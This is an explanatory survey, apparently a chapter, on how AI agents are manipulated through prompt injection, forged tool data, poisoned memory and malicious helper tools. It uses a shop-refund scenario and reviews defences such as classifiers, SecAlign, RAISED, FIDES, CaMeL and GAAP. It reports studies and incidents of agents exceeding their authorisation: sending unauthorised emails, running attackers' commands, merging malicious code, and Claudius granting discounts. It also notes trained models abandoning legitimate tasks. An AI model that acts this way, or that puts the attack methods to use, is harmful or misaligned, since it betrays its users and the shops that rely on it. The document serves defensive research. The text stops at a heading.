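Wu and colleagues' results suggest that an attack's success depends more on whether its objective seems to fit the user's task than on whether its lure is credible. They varied whether the lure contradicted something the agent already knew, such as a bank's real web address, and whether the attacker's objective conflicted with the user's goal. Knowing the right facts gave the agents very little protection. When the objective clearly conflicted with the goal, attacks succeeded 53.4% of the time if the lure contradicted known facts and 55.4% if it did not. When the objective seemed consistent with the goal, the rates were 72.4% and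 75.2%.

A smaller experiment tested how the wording of a request affected the attack. The user asked the agent to register for a particular course, and the team added an unnecessary request at the end of the form. The attack succeeded 55.0% of the time when the page gave no reason for the extra request. The rate rose to 78.4% when the page presented the request as part of registering for that course, and fell to 48.4% when it named a different course.

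Agents can also exceed what the user authorised even when no one lies to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 email threads in which a colleague made one request that the user had authorised and another, to send an outside message, that the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user explicitly said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

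In another 300 scenarios, a user delegated one kind of work and somebody then requested a different kind. The three models tested carried out between 29.9% and 36.2% of these requests. After the models had seen a few legitimate requests, which clarified what the user had in mind, the rates fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker who gives a false purpose is therefore often encouraging an agent to do something it already tends to do.

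Older agents were vulnerable to an even simpler attack. In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) placed a harmless, unrelated request, such as a sum, before a malicious one. The attack's average success rate across four models of that period rose from 41.9% to 76.4%, and its success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 9.3% to 54.1%.

The sum gives the agent no reason to make a bank transfer, so it is not a false claim in the usual sense. These agents alternated between written reasoning and action. Nakash and colleagues think the agents judged safety mainly while reasoning, and rarely reconsidered an action once it appeared there. The harmless request helped the malicious one get into the reasoning. When the researchers wrote the harmful action directly into the agent's reasoning, the average success rate was 87.8%, even without the sum. Developers have since replaced the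 models tested, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

### False records

A careful agent might respond to Ana's email by looking up the sender's name, the order's status or a log of completed checks. An attacker who can falsify those records can plant false information there before the agent looks.

The false record does not have to contain an instruction. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that follows the user's intended sequence of actions exactly but takes a payment's destination from text an attacker controls. The outsider who gives the shop a false address for the courier's claims desk exploits the same weakness.

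In a more elaborate version, the attacker disguises text as data from the agent's own tools. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. For example, the email service normally supplies an email's sender field, but anyone can write anything in the body. A conventional program separates the two by strict rules, whereas a language model infers where one field ends and another begins, so an attacker can make part of the body look like a trustworthy field.

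The team demonstrated three forms of the attack on products already in use:

- A planted product review led web agents to click a purchase button when they meant to load more reviews. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
- A comment on a programming site appeared to come from a project's maintainer. The user had asked for the maintainer's fix, and the coding agent ran the attacker's command instead.
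- A proposed code change included a false record of its own inspection. The agent reviewed harmless code that the attacker had supplied for the purpose and merged the malicious code.

Both coding attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. These agents asked the user for confirmation first, but the reasons they showed were based on the same false records. The purchase attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which labels page elements with random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

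Choi and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, using an agent running on GPT-5.2. Attacks that falsified the data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 cases, compared with 0.2% of 935 older attacks that hid instructions in the data. Training against malicious instructions appears to have worked well, but it did not teach the model to check who had supplied a fact. Most of the added defences helped only partly, with attack success rates ranging from 22.2% to 50.0%. A strict form of data tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

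Models other than GPT-5.2 also have this weakness. In separate tests, the researchers gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a set of records and asked questions such as who had written the first comment. The models returned the attacker's false answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on ordinary structured records, and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on descriptions of web pages.

An attacker might also falsify the agent's own memory. Web agents often store a plan and consult it after each step. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) inserted false steps into the plan of Agent-E and false entries into the memory of Browser Use. Both agents ran mainly on GPT-4o. The agents had 45 ordinary web tasks, and the attacker wanted the user's name, address and date of birth.

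Two common defences, labelling outside content as data and warning the model about misuse, sharply reduced successful attacks through web pages. Attacks through memory still succeeded 46% of the time on Agent-E and 63% on Browser Use when they used false steps that led gradually from the user's task to the theft. On Browser Use, false entries unrelated to the task succeeded only 19% of the time.

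The subject of the false step also mattered. In a separate set of tests on Agent-E, false steps that dictated an opinion changed the agent's answer 94.7% of the time, while those that contradicted a checkable fact did so 18.7% of the time. An agent asked for the most populous country can compare the false step with a definite answer, which it can't do when asked for the most influential product.

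Patlan and colleagues call their attacker restricted because it can't alter the user's request or the web pages. But it can write to the agent's stored memory, which Ana can't do just by sending an email. An attacker would need poorly protected storage, a compromised browser extension, or an earlier deception that the agent had saved. The last is the most relevant to the shop. If the agent writes in its notes that Ana returned the machine, it may treat her claim as the shop's own information in a later task.

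### A shop run by an agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* is the best first-hand account of people talking an agent into bad decisions outside these test environments. In 2025 the company let a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent could choose stock, set prices and talk to customers, who were Anthropic employees.

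The employees persuaded Claudius to issue many discount codes and to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. Claudius controlled the prices, so all of this was within its powers. After an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Much of the persuasion was ordinary pleading rather than deception, so it is stronger evidence that Claudius tended to accommodate people than that it was easily misled by false claims.

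Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), which covers a later phase with newer models, describes a clearer case. Claudius was holding a vote on what to name the agent that would act as the shop's chief executive. An employee told it that their entire part of the organisation had voted for a particular name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After a further suggestion, it announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The experimenters had to restore control to the agent they had chosen.

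That agent was also a weak safeguard, approving Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents used the same model and shared many blind spots. It suspects that many of the problems came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

Anthropic also gave the agent to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. According to the news aggregator Particle News, the reporters used fabricated PDFs and fake board minutes to convince it to stop trying to make a profit. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses at more than $1,000. Both accounts are second-hand. They describe an attack that combined false records with false approval, since the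 minutes purported to show a board decision.

Anthropic had added no new defences against this kind of manipulation and invited people to try it. The episodes show that people without special tools can mislead a working agent through ordinary conversation, but they leave open how an agent with such defences would have fared against the same customers.

### Success rates and frequency in use

A laboratory success rate estimates how often an attack works when someone tries it, but the number of incidents also depends on how often people try it. If the shop's agent handles N complaints a year, a share q of them contain a prepared false claim, and a share s of those claims succeed, the shop should expect N × q × s fraudulent refunds a year. With 10,000 complaints and a 60% success rate, that is six fraudulent refunds if one complaint in 1,000 is an attack, and 120 if one in 50 is. The experiments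 estimate s under particular conditions, but they don't measure q.

Project Vend shows how q can change while the agent stays equally easy to fool. Anthropic noticed that its employees tried to fool the agent less often as the novelty wore off, which was one reason it brought in the reporters. A shop that pays cash refunds gives people a more lasting motive than an office joke does.

The value of s also depends on what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker knew the assistant's instructions, and the attacker in the memory experiments had write access. Success could mean one unwanted email, a wrong answer about a comment's author, or the theft of personal details. Averaging these rates or ranking the attacks by them would make little sense.

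The Hacker News wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no public reports of agent data injection being used outside research. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack was valid, but Choi said nobody had told the team of any fix, shipped or planned. The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A fraudulent refund to Ana leaves the same entry in the payment log as an honest one, and the shop might discover the fraud only when somebody counts the coffee machines in the warehouse.

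## Screening messages and training the model

The shop can try three inexpensive defences before it changes what its agent is allowed to do. It can scan incoming text with a classifier, choose a model whose developer has trained it to resist injection, or add a warning to the agent's instructions. All three work fairly well against text that looks like an injected command, but much less well against plausible false information.

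### Classifiers that scan incoming text

An injection classifier is usually a small model that scores each tool result before the agent reads it. If the score passes a threshold, the software drops the text, or stops the task and refers it to a person. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls this the easiest defence to deploy because the developer doesn't have to change the agent or its model.

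The classifier learns from examples of attacks and harmless text. Many known attacks address the model directly and tell it to ignore its earlier instructions, and an ordinary order record contains no such instructions. Liu tested fifteen classifiers on tool results from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless results, the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of the injections in AgentDojo and 57.9% in τ-bench. The best classifier, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% in AgentDojo and 100% in τ-bench.

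Other classifiers would have made the agent nearly useless. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged anywhere from none to over 90% of harmless tool results, and one false alarm is enough to block a task. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change, and would have stopped 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks.

PIGuard had the best detection score on BIPIA, an older collection of attacks in emails, tables and code. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 95.1% of injections there but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the tool results containing the other nine. Liu concludes that a classifier works on inputs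 whose form resembles its training data, and that training on an attack's wording helps little in a new setting.

Corrections for false alarms have the same weakness. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that extra harmless training examples reduced false alarms mainly on text resembling those examples.

A developer can instead ask a general-purpose language model to judge each tool result, optionally showing it the user's request. Liu's two judges caught between 54% and 78% of injections, fewer than the best small classifiers did. Results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one judge's detection rate ranged from 11% to 93% across four wordings, and the wording that reached 93% also flagged 91.1% of harmless emails in one collection.

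### Training the model to distrust tool output

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) train the agent's own model on pairs of answers. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a dish, and the data contains the dish's name followed by an unrelated question about yoga. The preferred answer gives the recipe, and the rejected answer discusses yoga. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

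When the team always put the injected question at the end of the data in these training examples, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own request, and often returned nothing. Moving about half the injections to the beginning raised the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. With this change, training Llama-3.3-70B reduced the attack success rate from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, another set of simulated attacks.

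OpenAI trains its models to give the system's instructions the highest priority, followed by the developer's, the user's and finally text from tools. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines this ranking as a procedure. The model starts with every possible response and goes through the instructions from the highest rank down. Each instruction narrows the set of acceptable responses, but the model ignores any instruction that would leave none. During training, a second model keeps writing new conflicting instructions, and some tasks penalise needless refusals. This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

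Training also appears to help in live products. OpenAI reports that most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT try to make the model send secrets from a conversation to an outsider, and that most of these fail because the trained model refuses.

But Ana's claim that the warehouse has her coffee machine isn't an instruction, and it doesn't conflict with anything the employee said, so a ranking of instructions gives the agent no reason to reject it. Chen and colleagues say that their method doesn't protect the agent when the agent itself must decide which part of its input to follow. The shop's agent has to do something similar whenever it settles a complaint, because some of the facts are in the customer's email.

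### Warnings in the prompt

Developers can also put the defence in the prompt. "Spotlighting" uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. Both are meant to keep the model focused on the user's task.

Neither sandwiching nor spotlighting helped much when Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, tried them on Gemma, a small open model from Google. The attack success rate on AgentDojo was 39.5% without a defence, 34.1% with sandwiching and 43.9% with spotlighting. Fixed tests can also overstate how well a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve defences, including these two and several kinds of training. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original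 evaluations had reported rates near zero.

### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built a dataset of 4,200 pairs of business emails to test whether these defences help when an attack contains no suspicious wording. The two emails in a pair share nearly all their text, but one contains a clause that falsely claims authority, such as a statement that company policy has already cleared the recipient's assistant to send confirmations. The other has a neutral clause in its place, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine. Both clauses mention the assistant, so the mention alone doesn't distinguish the attack from the neutral email.

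Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the classifiers told the two kinds of email apart. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen email with the false claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one, so a perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The original Prompt Guard scored 0.43, so it rated the neutral email as more suspicious slightly more often than not. Prompt Guard 2, which did fairly well in Liu's tests, scored 0.59.

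Better training data might raise those figures, since the false claims are visible in the text. But a classifier reads only the email, which doesn't show what the user has authorised. OpenAI makes the same point about filters in general, saying that catching a well-developed attack amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then gave the emails to an assistant that could send replies. Under a restrictive delegation, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. Under a permissive one, the user asked it to reply where needed. The experiment compared Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained to resist injection. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

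| | Restrictive, neutral email | Restrictive, false authority | Permissive, neutral email | Permissive, false authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The trained model sent unauthorised replies far more often than the original. The false claim raised the rate by only 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. The models would have sent most of the unauthorised replies without it, because both often treated a request for a summary as permission to reply. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how these models handle delegation than about how susceptible they are to false claims.

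A separate test used 4,300 injections that people had written for a public competition. The assistant had to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. For a shop that wants to know when somebody is attacking it, silently ignoring an injection is worse than reporting it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have suppressed reactions to particular patterns of text, or may have been based on the simplifying assumption that outside text never justifies an action. They didn't test either explanation. They also compared only one trained model with its base model, so the finding may not extend to other model families or training methods. A language model wrote the emails, and some of the published pairs differ in a neighbouring sentence as well as the key clause.

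The assistant's instructions may also have raised the sending rates. They told it to send emails without asking first whenever appropriate, and listed common communication norms among the criteria for an appropriate email. Answering a colleague who has invited an automated reply arguably fits those norms. Both models had the same instructions, so this doesn't explain the gap between them.

### Role confusion

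To resist injection, a model has to know who wrote each part of its input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* presents evidence that models judge this mainly by how the text sounds, and much less by the markers that label it as coming from the user or a tool.

The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and its final answer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to identify the role. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. When the researchers put real users' messages inside tool markers, the probe still assigned an average probability of 76% to 88% to the user role, depending on the model. The probability it assigned to the tool role never exceeded 20%.

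This misreading also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the command stayed the same but the text around it varied, sometimes with an explicit claim that the user had written the command. When the attempts were grouped by how strongly the model registered them as user text, 2% succeeded in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

On this account, models pass injection tests largely by memorising what attacks look like, so attacks with new wording succeed. That would explain why defences that scored very well on fixed tests failed against Nasr and colleagues' adapted attacks. But the probes cover only four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may track roles better.

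Role confusion would help explain why an agent follows the forged note from the shop's manager, or the forged user messages in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adaptive email experiment. It doesn't explain Ana's refund well, because an agent could correctly identify Ana as the writer of the sentence about the warehouse and still accept it as true.

### Worked examples of a defence

A prompt can contain demonstrations as well as warnings. In *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, Yang, Ci and Shou (2025) added nine examples of deceptive pages, three for each type of attack, to the prompts of agents that operate a computer screen. Each example paired a page and a task with a good response, which listed the suspicious elements to ignore before giving an action. For two of the three agents, they also added harmless examples, with responses that reported nothing unusual, so that the agents wouldn't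 become suspicious of everything.

With GPT-4o, the examples reduced the success rate of fake pop-up windows from 58.3% to 5.1%, while a written warning to ignore pop-ups reduced it only to 53.8%. The examples also reduced attacks that hid false form fields in a page's code by 74.6% on average, whereas the warning made those attacks slightly more successful. With the examples, distracting advertisements stopped working. Ordinary performance fell from 87.7% to 84.8% in one test and rose in another.

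In a further experiment with pop-ups, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time when the agent analysed the risks before planning its action, and 5.7% of the time when it planned first. In one failure, the agent decided to click on the pop-up and then used its risk analysis to justify the decision. Even examples with different designs and tricks from the real attack reduced its success rate to 6.4%.

These were known attacks on models from 2024, and nobody adapted the attacks to the defence. In the hidden-field tests, Yang and colleagues also counted a refusal to use any field as a success, because the agent had no way to tell the real field from the false one. The shop could borrow the method by showing its agent how to list which of an email's claims no shop record supports before considering a refund. That might draw attention to Ana's claim about the warehouse, but the agent would still need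 a way to check it.

### Training aimed at context

Newer training tries to preserve an agent's ability to act on useful outside information. Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained to resist prompt injection sometimes abandon legitimate tasks halfway. In one case, a user told the agent to complete a password change without further help. The original model found the verification code through its tools and finished the job, while the trained model stopped and asked the user for the code.

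In their method, RAISED, a frozen copy of the model generates small tasks with working tools. Many of these tasks can be completed only by following guidance in a tool result. The frozen copy solves the tasks, then writes injections to insert into the tool results. A second copy learns to give each next word the same probability that the frozen copy gave it without the injection, whether or not the injection is present. It therefore learns to ignore the injected text while still following the legitimate guidance around it.

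On AgentDojo, this reduced Gemma's attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0%, while its completion rate for ordinary tasks fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%. SecAlign++, the version of Chen and colleagues' method used for comparison, stopped about as many attacks, but the completion rate with it was 77.3%. The gap in completion rates was wider on AgentDyn, where outside text may contain instructions that the agent has to follow. The rate there was 60.0% with RAISED, 45.6% with SecAlign++ and 61.7% with no defence.

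RAISED's training attacks still differ from Ana's. The copy that writes them can't see the user's request, so it can't tailor a lie to the task. The tests also used only fixed attacks. The method preserves the original model's mistakes, so if that model answers emails when the user wanted only a summary, the trained copy probably will too.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose training models on pairs of scenarios that look alike but differ in what the user has delegated. This would directly address the failure in their email tests, but they haven't tried it yet.

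### When screening is worth its cost

Suppose the shop scans one email for each of 10,000 complaints a year, and ten of those emails contain a crude injected command. A classifier that catches 70% of such attacks and flags 1% of harmless emails will stop seven attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. If an employee takes two minutes to check each flagged email, the checks take less than four hours a year, which is worthwhile. But if the software discards flagged emails automatically, about 100 honest customers get no answer.

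If the ten attacks are instead lies like Ana's, and the classifier can't distinguish them from honest complaints, it will flag them at the same 1% rate and probably catch none. It will still raise just as many false alarms.

Scanning more text produces more false alarms. If a task involves five tool results and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. Discarding a flagged result also discards any useful information in it. In Dhouib and colleagues' tests, Prompt Guard 2 reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%.

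Liu advises developers to measure false alarms on their own agent's tool results, since a classifier's record on ordinary prose doesn't predict them. Liu also advises preferring a classifier whose training data resembled those results. The shop can measure false alarms on last month's order records and emails before it buys a classifier. If false alarms are rare and an employee can review them, screening is worth having against crude attacks. It doesn't justify letting the agent pay larger refunds, because a customer who lies about a parcel will usually pass the scan.

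## Limiting the data an agent can see and send

Data visibility constraints limit what an agent can read and where that data can go afterwards. A misled agent can't leak a record it never received, and software outside the model can block it from sending records it has read.

Limits on the data an agent can see and send can help when Ana tries to obtain Ben's details by claiming that her order is under his name. The shop could withhold Ben's record from the agent, or let the agent read it but block any email containing his details. Neither measure requires the agent to detect that Ana's claim is false.

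### Tools that ask for other tools' data

Data can also leave through the agent's own tools. Many developers give their agents tools written by strangers, and each tool receives whatever the model puts in its arguments. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called cross-tool harvesting. The attacker publishes a tool and describes it as a helper for a popular one, for example as a way to check its input. The model infers from this description that the task needs the helper, and gives it data meant for other tools.

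The helper tool can't read other tools' results itself, so it depends on the model to pass them on. In one demonstration, a tool was presented as a way to validate the location in a search for the nearest airport. It also requested the user's current physical address, supposedly to warn of a mismatch. Whenever the agent had the address, it supplied it.

Li and colleagues wrote a program that generates a malicious helper for a given tool and runs an agent on tasks that need that tool. They tested 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex with GPT-4o, placing the helper either just before or just after the real tool, with five attempts in each position. The helper collected data at least once for 48 of the 66 tools (72%).

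A tool counted as vulnerable if at least one attempt succeeded, so 72% is not the success rate of a single attempt. In a further test on ten of the vulnerable tools, harvesting succeeded 49.4% of the time when the helper ran first and 45.8% when it ran second. The attacker must also get the helper into the agent's set of tools. Li and colleagues consider this realistic because developers often import tools in bundles and tools in public collections get little vetting.

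### Withholding data the task does not need

Data minimisation means giving an agent only the data its current task needs. If the agent decides what to reveal after reading a stranger's message, the stranger can influence the decision.

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, demonstrated the problem with a personal assistant that held a user's whole profile and answered questions from outsiders, such as a restaurant taking a booking. The restaurant doesn't need to know the user's age. But when the restaurant wrote that aliens were invading and that revealing the user's age would protect the Earth, the assistant could conclude that sharing it was appropriate. Bagdasarian and colleagues call this context hijacking.

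Their defence divides the work between two language models:

1. The user states the task, such as booking a table at a particular restaurant.
2. One model, the minimiser, receives the task, the user's data and a general privacy instruction. It decides for each item whether the task justifies revealing it.
3. The other model receives only the selected items and talks to the restaurant.
4. If the restaurant asks for something else, the system can refer the request to the user.

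The minimiser M computes the reduced data as U_min = M(t, U), where t is the task and U is all the user's data. The restaurant's question is not an input to M, so no wording of it can enlarge U_min.

The tests used invented user profiles, and the models are now old. An ordinary assistant running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94.4% of the data it should have withheld when outsiders asked plainly, but only 45.2% under attack. AirGapAgent withheld 96.7% under attack, but it supplied only 87.3% of the information the task called for, compared with 98.2% for the ordinary assistant. Gemini Ultra generated the labels for which data was appropriate to share, which favours agents that run on it. With GPT-4, AirGapAgent withheld 86.8% under attack and the ordinary assistant 31.4%.

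The order of the steps protects the data, so the protection doesn't rely on a model resisting persuasion. However, the minimiser needs a specific description of the task to work well. When it knew only the general domain, such as scheduling or recommendations, the share of private data withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. For film recommendations, the share fell from 95.7% to 50.0%.

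"Settle Ana's complaint" is also rather vague, and a minimiser might include other customers' records in case they mattered. If the task were "Settle Ana's complaint about order 5512", the minimiser would only need to include her email, her record and that order. The agent then couldn't access Ben's details, whatever Ana wrote.

Filtering data after the agent has received it appears to work less well than withholding it from the start. Li and colleagues placed a filter modelled on AirGapAgent between an agent and its tools to remove unnecessary data from each tool call. The helper still harvested data 54.9% of the time when it ran first, slightly more than without the filter, and 43.8% of the time when it ran second. The agent already held the data, and the helper's requests looked like part of the task. Withholding the user's home address would protect it during an airport search that doesn't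 need it, but would not protect the data that the search does need.

### Labels that travel with the data

Some tasks require an agent to read data that not everyone involved is allowed to see. For example, an employee who wants to compare two customers' complaints has to let the agent read both. Information-flow control lets the agent read such data and tracks where the data goes. Software outside the model labels each piece of data, and a guard uses the labels to check each tool call before it runs.

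Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe such a system, FIDES, developed at Microsoft. One part of each label lists who may read the data. The other marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. When a model produces text z from inputs x and y, the software can't tell which input influenced the result, so z inherits the restrictions of both:

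readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The text z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted. The guard can then apply two rules:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential call, such as a refund, may run only if the decision to make it came from trusted data. A policy can require the arguments to be trusted too.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data may run only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data.

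In the shop, the agent reads Ana's email, looks up Ben's record and writes a summary of what it has found. The labels are as follows:

| Data | Permitted readers | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's task | everyone | yes |
| Ana's email | Ana, shop staff | no |
| Ben's record, as stored | Ben, shop staff | yes |
| Agent's summary of both | shop staff | no |

The agent now tries to email the summary to Ana. Only shop staff may read it, so the permitted-flow rule stops the email. Rewording the summary would not get around the rule. If the agent described Ben's address as "a flat near the station", the new text would carry the same label, so still only shop staff could read it.

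The trusted-action rule would also stop Ana's fraudulent refund, because the agent decides on it after reading her email. But it would stop every honest refund that the agent decides on after reading an email, too.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planning model

FIDES reduces this drawback by hiding untrusted text from the planning model, which chooses the tool calls. It stores Ana's email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or use a quarantined model, a second language model without tools, to extract information from it. FIDES stores the result in another variable. The planning model can also open a variable, but its input then becomes untrusted, and the guard blocks any later call that requires a trusted decision.

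Developers can make an exception for very short answers. A yes or no extracted from untrusted text carries one bit of information, too little to contain a malicious instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. This is reasonable against injected commands, but a "yes" is all Ana needs to get her refund. If the quarantined model answers "yes" when asked whether she has returned the machine, the agent pays the refund with no evidence beyond her own claim.

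Hidden variables can also expose Ben's record if the shop combines the two rules carelessly. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, allow a call to send data if it satisfies either rule. They reason that a decision made from trusted data reflects what the user wants, even if the recipient is not a listed reader.

Suppose the quarantined model extracts Ben's name from Ana's email, and the lookup tool uses this hidden name to fetch his record. The planning model then emails the hidden record to Ana, whose address came from the employee. Because the planning model has read nothing untrusted, the trusted-action rule allows the call and Ana receives Ben's details, unless the rule also covers the body of the email. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter policy that requires both trusted action and permitted flow. For customer records,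 the shop should always require permitted flow.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, using an attack known to work well against that model. After checking the results by hand, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. They did not count attacks that changed the wording of a text but not the agent's actions, so a user could still have received a false summary. They also marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, whereas a shop has to label its data without knowing where an attack will appear.

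The rules considerably reduced utility. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hidden variables recovered part of the loss in every task category except travel. The ordinary agent lost nothing on travel tasks because many of them use tools that the rules permit even after the agent has read untrusted text. GPT-4o also had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

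### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. A planning model writes a program for the whole task before any tool runs. An interpreter then executes the program, tracks the labels and checks each disclosure against a fixed policy. A quarantined model can read untrusted text and return values to the program, but the planning model can't revise the program in response.

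If an employee asks the agent to tell Ana the status of order 5512, the program might look up the order, extract its status and email it to the address on the order. Nothing in Ana's emails can add a refund to this program. But if the program takes a value from her email, she can supply a false one, as in the *SPA* attack.

A fixed plan also prevents the agent from adapting. If the order record shows that the shop moved the return to a second order, a program written without that case in mind has no step for looking up the second order. Stanley and colleagues cite a result in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, where many necessary steps become clear only during the task.

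In the researchers' own AgentDojo test, CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. The comparison is not exact because they ran the other systems on GPT-5.6-Sol but ran CaMeL on GPT-5, where it performed much better. They left CaMeL out of their attack tests, which would have required putting private data in the prompt, where CaMeL can't guarantee that the data stays secret.

### GAAP and the user's own permissions

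Stanley and colleagues' execution environment, GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), is designed to protect private data even if an attacker controls the model. It works as follows when a user asks an agent to check in for a flight:

1. The user refers to "my passport number" without typing the number, which GAAP keeps in a store outside the model.
2. The model writes a plan in a simple language. GAAP's interpreter runs the plan, fetches the number and labels it with its name.
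3. Before each outside call, the interpreter determines who would receive which items. It uses annotations written for each tool. For an email tool, for example, the annotation identifies the recipient by the address in the "to" field.
4. GAAP looks for an earlier decision by the user about that item and recipient. If it finds none, it pauses and asks.
5. GAAP records the disclosure in a log. If the airline later returns a check-in confirmation, GAAP treats it as possibly containing the passport number and checks for permission before the agent emails it to a friend.

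Unlike CaMeL, GAAP can show the model selected results and let it write a new plan, which inherits the labels of those results. GAAP also protects against leaks through the choice of action. An attacker might tell the agent to call one tool if the user has diabetes and another if not, then watch which call arrives. FIDES doesn't prevent this because it restricts only data that flows directly into a call. GAAP attaches the diabetes label to both branches, so either call needs permission to reveal whether the user has diabetes.

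The attack tests combined seven attacks with 20 tasks, such as ordering food and completing a tax form. One attack replaced a file with a false error message that instructed the agent to email out a list of the user's files. Another used an instruction to add the user's phone number to every tool call. No attack succeeded against GAAP. All seven succeeded on some tasks against an unprotected agent, and five succeeded on some tasks when a second model judged each call. Stanley and colleagues set the permissions in advance where they could, so the tests measured how well GAAP enforces users' decisions, not whether those decisions are good.

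GAAP failed two more of these 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, but in those two tests the team assumed that the user approved every disclosure. Running both tests with GAAP cost 2.9 times as much as with the unprotected agent, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28.

GAAP guarantees only confidentiality. An attacker can still change what the agent does, as long as the change doesn't disclose data without permission, so GAAP would not stop Ana's false refund. The shop would also have to adapt GAAP, because the system prompts users for permission to disclose their own data, and an employee who approved the disclosure of Ben's address would be deciding for him.

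### When labels restrict everything

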